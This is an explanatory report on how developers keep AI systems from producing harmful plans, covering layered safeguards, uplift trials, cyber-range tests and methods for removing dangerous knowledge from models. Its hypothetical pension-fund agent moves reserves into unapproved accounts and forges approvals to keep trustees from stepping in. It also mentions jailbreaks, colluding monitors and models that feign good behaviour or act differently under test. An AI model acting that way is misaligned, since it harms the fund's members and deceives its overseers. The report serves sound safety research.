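# Methods for preventing AI systems from producing effective plans toward harmful ends

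## Harmful plans and the points at which they can be stopped

An AI system that can plan a clinical trial can also plan a fraud. Preventing harmful plans while still allowing useful ones is one of the practical problems of AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Developers of large models try to do this at many points: they remove dangerous material from the training text, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs, monitor accounts over time, and limit who gets access. None of these measures is dependable alone, so developers combine them, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

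A plan is a sequence of steps, with conditions and fallbacks, that its author chooses expecting it to achieve a goal. A planner is an AI system that produces plans, whether or not it also carries them out. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes planning as representing which actions cause which outcomes and picking the actions whose outcomes rate highly against some objective. Some programs do this by searching through possible sequences of actions, others by working backward from the desired result. Carlsmith also distinguishes the ability to produce a plan from the ability to act on one, which matters for prevention. For example, a model can write an excellent business plan on request without pursuing profit.

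An effective plan gives whoever follows it a substantially better chance of reaching the goal. Much of what a model might write for a would-be thief doesn't meet this standard. For example, "Get access to the accounts" restates the aim without explaining how to achieve it.

A harmful end is a goal that would do serious and unjustified damage to other people if someone reached it. Stealing pensioners' savings is harmful under nearly any law or moral view. People disagree more about organising a banned protest or leaking government documents, and the answer may depend on which government is judging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy against severe harm but leaves society to decide where the threshold for "severe" lies. This disagreement matters in practice because the same tools work whichever definition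 of harm is applied. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the controls developers now build into models would also be useful to a censor.

### Plans and dangerous facts

A fictional scheme to steal a pension fund's assets has four stages: studying the target, gaining trust, forging authority, and moving the money.

Almost nothing in the plan to steal from the fund is secret, and most of its steps are harmless on their own. An auditor studies the fund much as a thief would, a new supplier tries to win the staff's trust, and the fund's own treasury moves large sums every week. Only the forgery is clearly wrong by itself. The danger comes from choosing these steps, ordering them so that each makes the next possible, and revising them when something goes wrong.

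A method for making a pathogen more transmissible is hazardous as a single piece of text, which a developer can hope to find and delete from the training data. No similar deletion would prevent a model from planning the pension scheme, because the scheme relies on ordinary knowledge of how offices and banks work. Planning skill can also make up for missing facts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without certain dangerous knowledge could still use it when it was included in the request.

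Knowledge or help is dual use when it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes the problem this creates for developers, whose blanket restrictions stifle beneficial uses and whose permissive policies enable misuse. For example, a model that refuses to discuss how a fund authorises payments withholds that information from auditors who protect the fund as well as from thieves.

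### Misuse and misalignment

The goal behind a harmful plan can come from a person or from the AI system. Shah and colleagues call it misuse when a user intentionally directs a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment when the system itself knowingly causes such harm. They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover any harmful output whose cause lies inside the system or its training, even if the model could not state that cause. They set aside mistakes, in which the system lacks the information to foresee the harm, and structural risks, in which harm arises from the interaction of many parties, none of them solely at fault.

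In the misuse version of the pension scheme, a thief asks a chatbot for the plan and carries it out, so the chatbot only has to write it. In the misalignment version, the fund itself runs an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools with little supervision, and the agent's training rewarded high reported returns. The agent finds that it can report higher returns by moving reserves into accounts the trustees have not approved, and that forging an approval would keep the trustees from interfering. Nobody asked for this plan, so the agent would have to carry it out as well as write it.

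The two cases call for partly different safeguards. Vetting customers keeps out some thieves but does nothing about the agent, whose users are honest. Training a model to decline harmful requests doesn't help with the agent either, because nobody makes a harmful request. Against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose better supervision during training, so that the model learns the intended goals. In case it doesn't, they propose that the developer also treat the model as an untrusted insider, with narrow permissions, logs and constant monitoring.

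Other tools work against both sources of harm. These include content filters, classifiers (models that score text as permitted or prohibited) and probes (small detectors that read a model's internal activity), according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. This overlap is useful because the two sources can combine. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person.

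Refusal depends on the model, which learns in training when to refuse. A user can get around this with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its developer meant it to withhold, and a misaligned model might not refuse in the first place. A filter is separate software, so it can block an answer even when the model doesn't refuse.

This independence has limits. Many filters are themselves language models, so the same disguise may fool both the filter and the model it checks. Shah and colleagues also warn of collusion, in which a misaligned monitor fails to report another system's bad actions. Filters also protect only where somebody runs them. Clifford noted in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the research organisation GovAI dating from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, that people who run a downloaded model on their own hardware can often disable its filters by changing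 a few lines of code.

### From training to execution

Where safeguards can act depends on how a language model is built and run. The model is a large network whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer shows the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights until it predicts text well, which takes weeks or months. Post-training refines the resulting base model with worked examples and with rewards for good answers. The developer then builds the model into a product by adding an interface, filters and often "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan ahead and use tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that many systems now also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When the developer keeps the weights private, every request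 and answer passes through computers the developer controls.

The developer has the first chance to stop the pension scheme, before the thief has an account. It can filter the training data, though for this crime there is little to remove. Post-training is more useful, because the developer can train the model to decline requests for help with theft. The developer can also restrict the aims and powers it gives the system. Before release, evaluators can test how much uplift the model provides, meaning how much better people do with it than with the other resources they have. If the results are worrying, the developer can reserve the strongest version for verified users.

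If the thief gets in anyway and asks plainly for a way to rob the fund, a classifier can flag the request as prohibited before the model processes it. If the classifier misses it, the model can refuse, though a more careful thief would hide the purpose of the request.

The model's reasoning may then reveal a harm that the wording of the request hid, for instance that the steps amount to theft. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can stop the process at that point. For the fund's own misaligned agent, this may be the earliest warning, since its instructions were harmless.

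After the model writes an answer, an output classifier judges it before the user receives it, so it can catch a usable plan for fraud even if the question looked harmless. A user planning fraud can respond by asking for one stage at a time over several weeks, and each reply may then be harmless on its own. Catching the scheme requires stateful monitoring, which judges each request together with earlier ones.

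How a plan can be stopped at execution depends on who carries it out. If a person does, the developer can no longer intervene, and the remaining obstacles are the controls at the fund and its bank. Shah and colleagues treat strengthening such outside defences as a separate safeguard, which they call societal readiness. If an AI agent carries out the plan, a gate can check each proposed message or payment before it is sent. Reviewers can also insist on examining the whole plan before they permit the first step.

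GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, groups developers' current safeguards into five practices at three levels. Filtering pre-training data and post-training apply to the model, while monitoring and access control apply to its deployment. Evaluation before release is a governance practice that informs the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards. The survey covers extreme misuse by non-state actors, chiefly through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it excludes ordinary fraud and misaligned agents. Clifford's earlier list included many of the same practices, but it relied on warning, restricting or banning users after suspicious behaviour rather than vetting them in advance.

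How hard a safeguard is to change also depends on the point at which it acts. *Position* notes that only well-resourced actors can substantially alter the pre-training data and retrain a model from scratch, while run-time controls need little computing power and are easy to modify. A developer can therefore repair a filter much faster than it can rebuild a model, but anyone who holds the weights can remove the filter just as quickly.

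### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a thief must get past four safeguards, each of which stops 90% of attempts. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of getting past all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. But if a single weakness, such as one way of disguising the thief's purpose, defeats all four whenever it defeats any of them, three of the safeguards add nothing and 1 attempt in 10 gets through. Testing each safeguard alone would give the same scores in both cases, even though a thousand times as many attempts succeed in the second.

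Even the better figure is a rate per attempt, so a thief who could make 10,000 independent attempts at those odds would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a good reason to close accounts after the first few failures.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states, "Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates gives the correct combined miss rate only if their misses are independent. In general, the second safeguard's miss rate must be measured on the attempts that the first missed, and each later safeguard's on the attempts that all earlier ones missed. Those attempts may be unusually well disguised, in which case later safeguards will do worse on them than their average scores suggest.

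*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether methods of making AI systems safe would fail together. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in 10 billion if their failures were independent, and in one case in 10 if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. They found that three of the methods that fit most easily into current training (learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model) share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour. The comparison relies on judgement rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but their explanation that the three methods depend on the same training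 process is plausible.

Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between the extremes. For two that examine the same input and miss it with probabilities p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that both miss as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With two safeguards that each miss 10%, the formula gives 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. In their own tests, multiplying separately measured rates understated what got past the assembled stack wherever the data were precise enough to tell.

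*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how independently gates fail at the execution stage, where they check an agent's proposed actions. The test set held 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Four gates were language models acting as judges, and the fifth was a list of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of an action. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have missed 1.1%, but it missed 5.2%. The rules alone did slightly worse than either judge, missing 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Yang estimated that a pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge between 1.8 and 2.1.

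The result supports mixing safeguards that work in different ways over adding more of the same. It does not show how well the mixture would hold up against a determined attacker, because nobody in the experiment was adapting to the safeguards. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules alone missed 52.9% on one set of unfamiliar cases. It is also unclear why the judges failed together. Some bad actions may be hard for anyone to recognise, and Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap this explains range from 32% to 62%.

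Because any one safeguard can block a request, adding safeguards stops more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. If four independent safeguards each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, together they block about 3.9%. The figure would probably be higher for the pension fund's auditor, who asks many of the same questions as the thief.

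## Measuring how well models plan harmful operations

The strength a safeguard needs depends on how much the model would help someone who got past it. Evaluators estimate this in four main ways. They can ask people to write attack plans, some with a model and some without, and have experts grade the results. They can run a randomised trial in which novices attempt part of an operation. They can test the model's relevant knowledge with an exam. Or they can give the model a goal, such as control of a simulated computer network, and let it pursue that goal without guidance.

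For the pension scheme, an exam might test knowledge of how banks authorise large payments. It would be cheap to run and easy to mark, but a model could answer every question correctly and still choose the wrong steps. A fraud investigator who graded whole plans would catch bad choices, though the grade would be only an opinion. Testing the plan on a mock fund with simulated staff and accounts would show whether it worked there, but not necessarily against a real fund. Most of the detailed public evidence concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks rather than fraud.

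### Grading attack plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early graded trial by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Twelve teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack, with three teams assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

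Eight experts then graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged whether the biology was feasible and four whether the operation was. The researchers combined the two scores, b and o, into a viability score:

V = √(b × o).

Viability is the geometric mean of a plan's operational and biological scores, so a plan that is strong on only one of them scores lower than it would with an ordinary average. One team scored 4.50 for its operation but 1.25 for its biology, which gave a viability of 2.37 instead of 2.88.

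Plans written with only the internet averaged 3.52, and plans written with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The graders found none of the plans satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully assist with planning a biological attack.

The study compared four teams with eight, so it could have missed a sizeable effect. Who was on a team also seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models scored only 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model. Another extra team, skilled at jailbreaking, scored 5.24, the highest in the study, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success in biology to diligent reading of published research. Its plan also skipped the graders' group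 discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that nobody should treat such a result as conclusive.

One of RAND's two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. The trial therefore tested the model together with its refusals, which is the right way to evaluate a product but a poor way to measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

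In planning trials reported in 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude models with their safeguards removed. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, while a control group used only basic internet resources. Graders at the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps of acquisition. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, reports groups of 8 to 10 people and lists no such trial from the other six developers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe the uplift Anthropic found as notable and as one reason it placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

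A model can improve a harmful plan without making it likely to succeed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that both Claude 4 models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors." Later models made fewer such errors. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that people using that model to write virology protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. These figures compare two models, so they don't measure the uplift over having no model. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

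All these results depend on experts, who are scarce. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, objects that some of the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few graders, replacing one could change the conclusion.

### The arithmetic of uplift

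Let p₀ be the chance that a harmful operation succeeds without the model and p₁ the chance with it. Uplift can mean either the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁/p₀. A model that raises the chance of success from 2% to 6% can therefore be described as adding four percentage points or as tripling the chance.

The difference between success rates with and without a model's help translates more directly into harm than the ratio does. If 100 groups made the attempt, a rise from 2% to 6% would mean about four more successes, and so would a rise from 30% to 34%, although the ratio would be 3 in the first case and only 1.13 in the second. The ratio is useful when nobody knows the true starting rate, as with biological attacks. An evaluator can measure it on a safer substitute task and assume it is the same for the real one, but that assumption is hard to check. Neither measure includes people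 who attempt a crime only because a model made it look feasible.

Trials also need to be large when success rates are low. In groups of 76 people, success rates of 2% and 6% would mean one or two successes against four or five, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 375 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6% at the conventional significance level. The planning trials at RAND and Anthropic were far smaller. Graded scores provide more information about each participant than pass or fail, but not enough to make up for groups of eight.

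### Novices at the bench and at the computer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with this kind of laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

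Four people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without access (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. This is weak evidence that the models had no effect and somewhat better evidence that they did not have a very large one.

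People with models tended to get further through the tasks than people without them. The gap was widest in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it agrees in direction with the cell-growing and intermediate-step results.

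Zhang and colleagues tested novices on problems they could solve at a computer and found much larger gains. Across eight sets of tasks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The 57 participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific training and programming experience, and each worked either only with models or only without them.

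Zhang and colleagues describe this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, but their interval for that figure is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, close to the rate they report. Accuracy itself rose by 12 percentage points, to about 3.4 times its starting level.

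| Trial and measure | Without a model | With a model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues: viability of attack plans, 1 to 9 | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 | not meaningful on a rating scale |
| Hong and colleagues: completed the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues: completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% | about +14 points | 1.25 |
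| Zhang and colleagues: accuracy on computer-based tasks | about 5% | over 17% | about +12 points | about 3.4 |

The choice of measure matters a lot in the last two rows. The gains in percentage points are similar, but one ratio is nearly three times the other because the starting rates were so different.

The two novice trials probably had different results because the participants did different kinds of tasks. Several of Zhang and colleagues' tasks were knowledge tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, in which participants select every correct statement about a practical laboratory problem. On that test, novices without a model scored 5.1%, experts without one scored 22.2%, and novices with models scored 27.7%. Selecting correct statements doesn't require manual skill, clean equipment or the patience to repeat failed steps. In the laboratory trial, participants in both groups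 named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the hardest tasks.

Inexperienced users may also get less help from a model than it can provide. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. A person who had learned when to defer to the model might therefore show much more uplift than these participants did. Both trials also used models from 2025 or earlier. Claude Mythos Preview alone scored 57.4% on the virology test (*Section 2*), so the trials provide little evidence about how much the models of late 2026 would help.

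### Attacking a simulated network

Computer attacks are easier to test from beginning to end, because evaluators can build a realistic target and let the model attack it. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through without human help. One of its earlier ranges required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute had deliberately left a route through that network, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

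The institute did not plant an attack route in a harder range called Zero Energy. The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research, and security specialists had reviewed its design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models received only an objective, administrative control of the company's research systems. They had to work out the intermediate goals themselves and recover when an approach failed, so the range tests planning as well as technical knowledge.

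The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run (12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

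The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public could get from them. Several other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, and one standard protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.

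The missing security team matters most for judging the plans, because a plan for a real break-in has to avoid attracting attention, or at least finish before anyone responds, and Zero Energy tested neither. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, suggests that evasion is a weaker point. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's individual network attack tasks but in only 52% of its evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but still judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

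In other respects Zero Energy may understate the danger. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute described its result as "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the model could improve on it. The test did not compare human attackers working with and without the models, so it measures capability but not uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance. Capability is the more relevant measure for an agent pursuing a harmful goal of its own, because the agent does not need to assist a person.

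The test is also relevant to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a developer decides in advance will trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach "Critical", the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. The model can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. Or, given only a broad aim, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

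The second criterion is almost a definition of an effective planner within one field. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. In September OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet it. The AI Security Institute considers Zero Energy to support the rating for both Astra models. That seems right, since both models got from a goal to a working attack by routes nobody had prepared. But "hardened" has no agreed measure, which may partly explain why Irregular and the institute reached different results on hardened targets.

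### What a score can establish

The institute's staff could grade the test without knowing how to break into Zero Energy, because they only had to check whether a model had obtained control of the research systems. They could do this even if the model took a route they would never have found, but graders of a written plan have no such check.

Experts could calibrate their scores if enough plans of the same type had been tried, but there have been few biological attacks. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. They reasonably offer these figures as evidence that such attacks are hard to carry out. With so few cases, nobody can say how much more often a plan scoring 7 would succeed than a plan scoring 4, so the scores can rank plans by expert opinion but can't be converted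 into probabilities of success.

Mistakes in execution widen the gap. The RAND graders assessed only planning, and the laboratory trial showed how many people fail at tasks even when detailed advice is available. But a flawed plan may still succeed if whoever follows it notices the flaws and adapts. Grading a static document doesn't account for this, whereas the Astra models could change their approach when an attempt failed.

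People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have produced, so graders may be able to judge some plans that are better than any they could write. An expert can check a clever plan step by step for broken assumptions. The RAND graders gave lower scores after discussion, which suggests that experts find more flaws together than separately. But a grader who finds no flaw in either of two plans cannot tell which is better, so scores cannot separate plans whose differences are beyond the graders' understanding. A rubric that awards marks for the steps experts expect may also penalise a plan for its best idea, if that idea makes one of those steps unnecessary. Fluent writing could instead inflate a plan's score by hiding a fatal error.

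Zhang and colleagues think that human experts are already losing the ability to evaluate models reliably in some areas. If so, trials graded by experts will become less informative as the plans become more dangerous, and evaluators will need more tests that score a plan by what happens when it is carried out. They could test fraud plans on a mock pension fund. For biological weapons, they can test parts of the operation with safer substitutes but cannot responsibly test the whole.

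Forecasting contests can measure one component of planning, which is predicting what each action will lead to. Because predictions are scored against what later happens, a contest can correctly score a forecaster who is better than everyone who set the questions. A high score would be evidence of good judgement about consequences, but it would not show that the forecaster could invent a useful action or adapt to other people's responses, for example when a bank changes its procedures after the first suspicious payment. Even a test with a clear outcome can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently.

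## Removing the knowledge that harmful plans need

If a plan depends on specialist knowledge, a planner without that knowledge will leave that part out or get it wrong. Developers can try to deprive a model of such knowledge in three ways. Data filtering deletes text about a dangerous subject before the model learns from it. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it performs badly on the subject. Newer methods steer what the model learns about the subject into a small set of its weights, which the developer then deletes.

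All three change the model itself, so they can keep some effect after someone downloads an open-weight model and switches off the filters around it. Researchers test this by retraining the altered model on the missing subject and measuring how quickly it learns it. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, many use WMDP, a public set of questions on topics related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

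### Filtering the training data

A modern training set holds at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read or for a large model to check at a reasonable cost. Filters therefore work in stages. A fast screen examines every document and clears most of them, and a slower, more accurate classifier scores the rest. The developer deletes the documents that score above a chosen threshold, and may add harmless ones to keep the training set the same size.

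*Deep Ignorance* describes a filter of this kind that the research group EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute built for hazardous biology. Its screen was a list of technical terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 91% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then sorted hazardous biology from ordinary biology in the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

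The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, on 550 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. Their strong filter deleted every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% of those in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. Their weak filter treated the main set the same way but applied the classifier to the final set, where it removed only 4.96% of the documents. The researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the training data still contained a normal amount of science.

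Ordinary WMDP questions are a poor measure of knowledge, because a model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version. They showed no overall decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

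The filtered models also resisted retraining. The researchers trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, and the models still lagged behind the unfiltered one. That was over ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. It is still a modest obstacle in absolute terms, since each attempt took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers think an attacker would have more trouble obtaining good text to train on, and they note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. An attacker who already had such a collection would also need the model less.

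Anthropic's experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of detecting dangerous documents. A large model following written instructions did best on a set of artificial examples, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller model that did almost as well. When they added the large model as a second step, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial examples differed too much from real documents. Whatever the cause, a filter's accuracy on sample documents only weakly predicts what a model trained on the filtered data will know.

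Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of prose, code and general knowledge. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the unfiltered model scored not far above chance, so the result is only weak evidence about models that can answer most of the questions. Chen and colleagues describe the model's size only as medium, do not report what share of the data they removed, and leave resistance to retraining for future work.

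Deleting a whole document because a few sentences are dangerous also discards its harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. The most effective version of their method replaced each medical token with a blank marker during training.

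The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering was more effective in the larger ones. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could match it with about one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. These ratios are large partly because prediction improves slowly as computing power increases. The filtered models' near-chance scores on two sets of medical exam questions are more telling. The missing knowledge also did not make the models harder to control, since after training to refuse medical questions, models with tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model.

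Filtering has drawbacks that these averages can hide. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. They conclude from the research so far that filtering works better on entire fields of science or engineering than on narrow topics within them. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective.

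### Unlearning

A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after training can try unlearning, which costs far less than training a new model. The method uses two collections of text: a forget set on the subject to be removed and a retain set on everything else. Further training adjusts the weights, θ, to minimise

L(θ) = F(θ) + λR(θ).

The term F gets smaller as the model gets worse on the forget set. R gets larger as the model's behaviour on the retain set drifts from the original, and λ sets how much weight the developer gives to preventing that drift. In the simplest version, F is the model's usual prediction error with the sign reversed, so training makes its predictions worse.

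A widely used method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the model's internal activity instead. Let h(x) be the activity that a text x produces in the model being altered, h₀(x) the activity it produced in the original model, and u a fixed random pattern. Then, in outline,

F = average of ‖h(x) − u‖² over the forget set,

R = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set.

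Training pushes the model's internal activations for dangerous text toward noise and keeps its activations for other text the same. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the activations for dangerous text in a direction unrelated to their original one.

Models altered in these ways do badly on questions about the forget set, and in *Deep Ignorance* circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores more than filtering did. But the effect is fragile. Circuit breaking soon stopped working when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text that contained none of the missing biology. The filtered models' scores did not change after the same retraining.

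Rathi and Radford also found that RMU becomes weaker relative to token removal as models get larger. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge after RMU took one-thirteenth as much text as after token removal. Newer methods have not solved the problem. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on one test of selective forgetting, while the best of the seven other methods tested scored 0.83. But both methods scored lower after the researchers retrained the models once on the forgotten material.

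The speed of recovery suggests that unlearning mostly blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights. A model that never learned virology has to learn it from the new text, while one that has lost access needs only a small correction. The weakness also matters for models whose weights stay private. Shilov and colleagues cite tests in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by using jailbreaks or rephrasing the question.

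### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training spreads knowledge of each subject across the network. Developers can instead decide before training where that knowledge will go. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), researchers trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters so that what it learned from 20 virology-related tokens went into a small part of its first eight layers. They then deleted that part and retrained the model on virology. Its prediction error on hazardous biology was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while its error on general web text was only 0.032 higher.

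Shilov and colleagues developed this idea into selective gradient masking. Before training, they set aside a few components in each layer of the network for the subject they meant to remove. They also sorted the training data into three groups, which the training process treated differently:

- When a text clearly belonged to the unwanted subject, only the reserved weights changed in response to it.
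- When a text clearly belonged elsewhere, the training process temporarily set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- When the label was uncertain, training proceeded normally and any weight could change.

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They then retrained it, along with models altered in other ways, until each predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

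| Method | Retraining steps needed | Biology text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million tokens |
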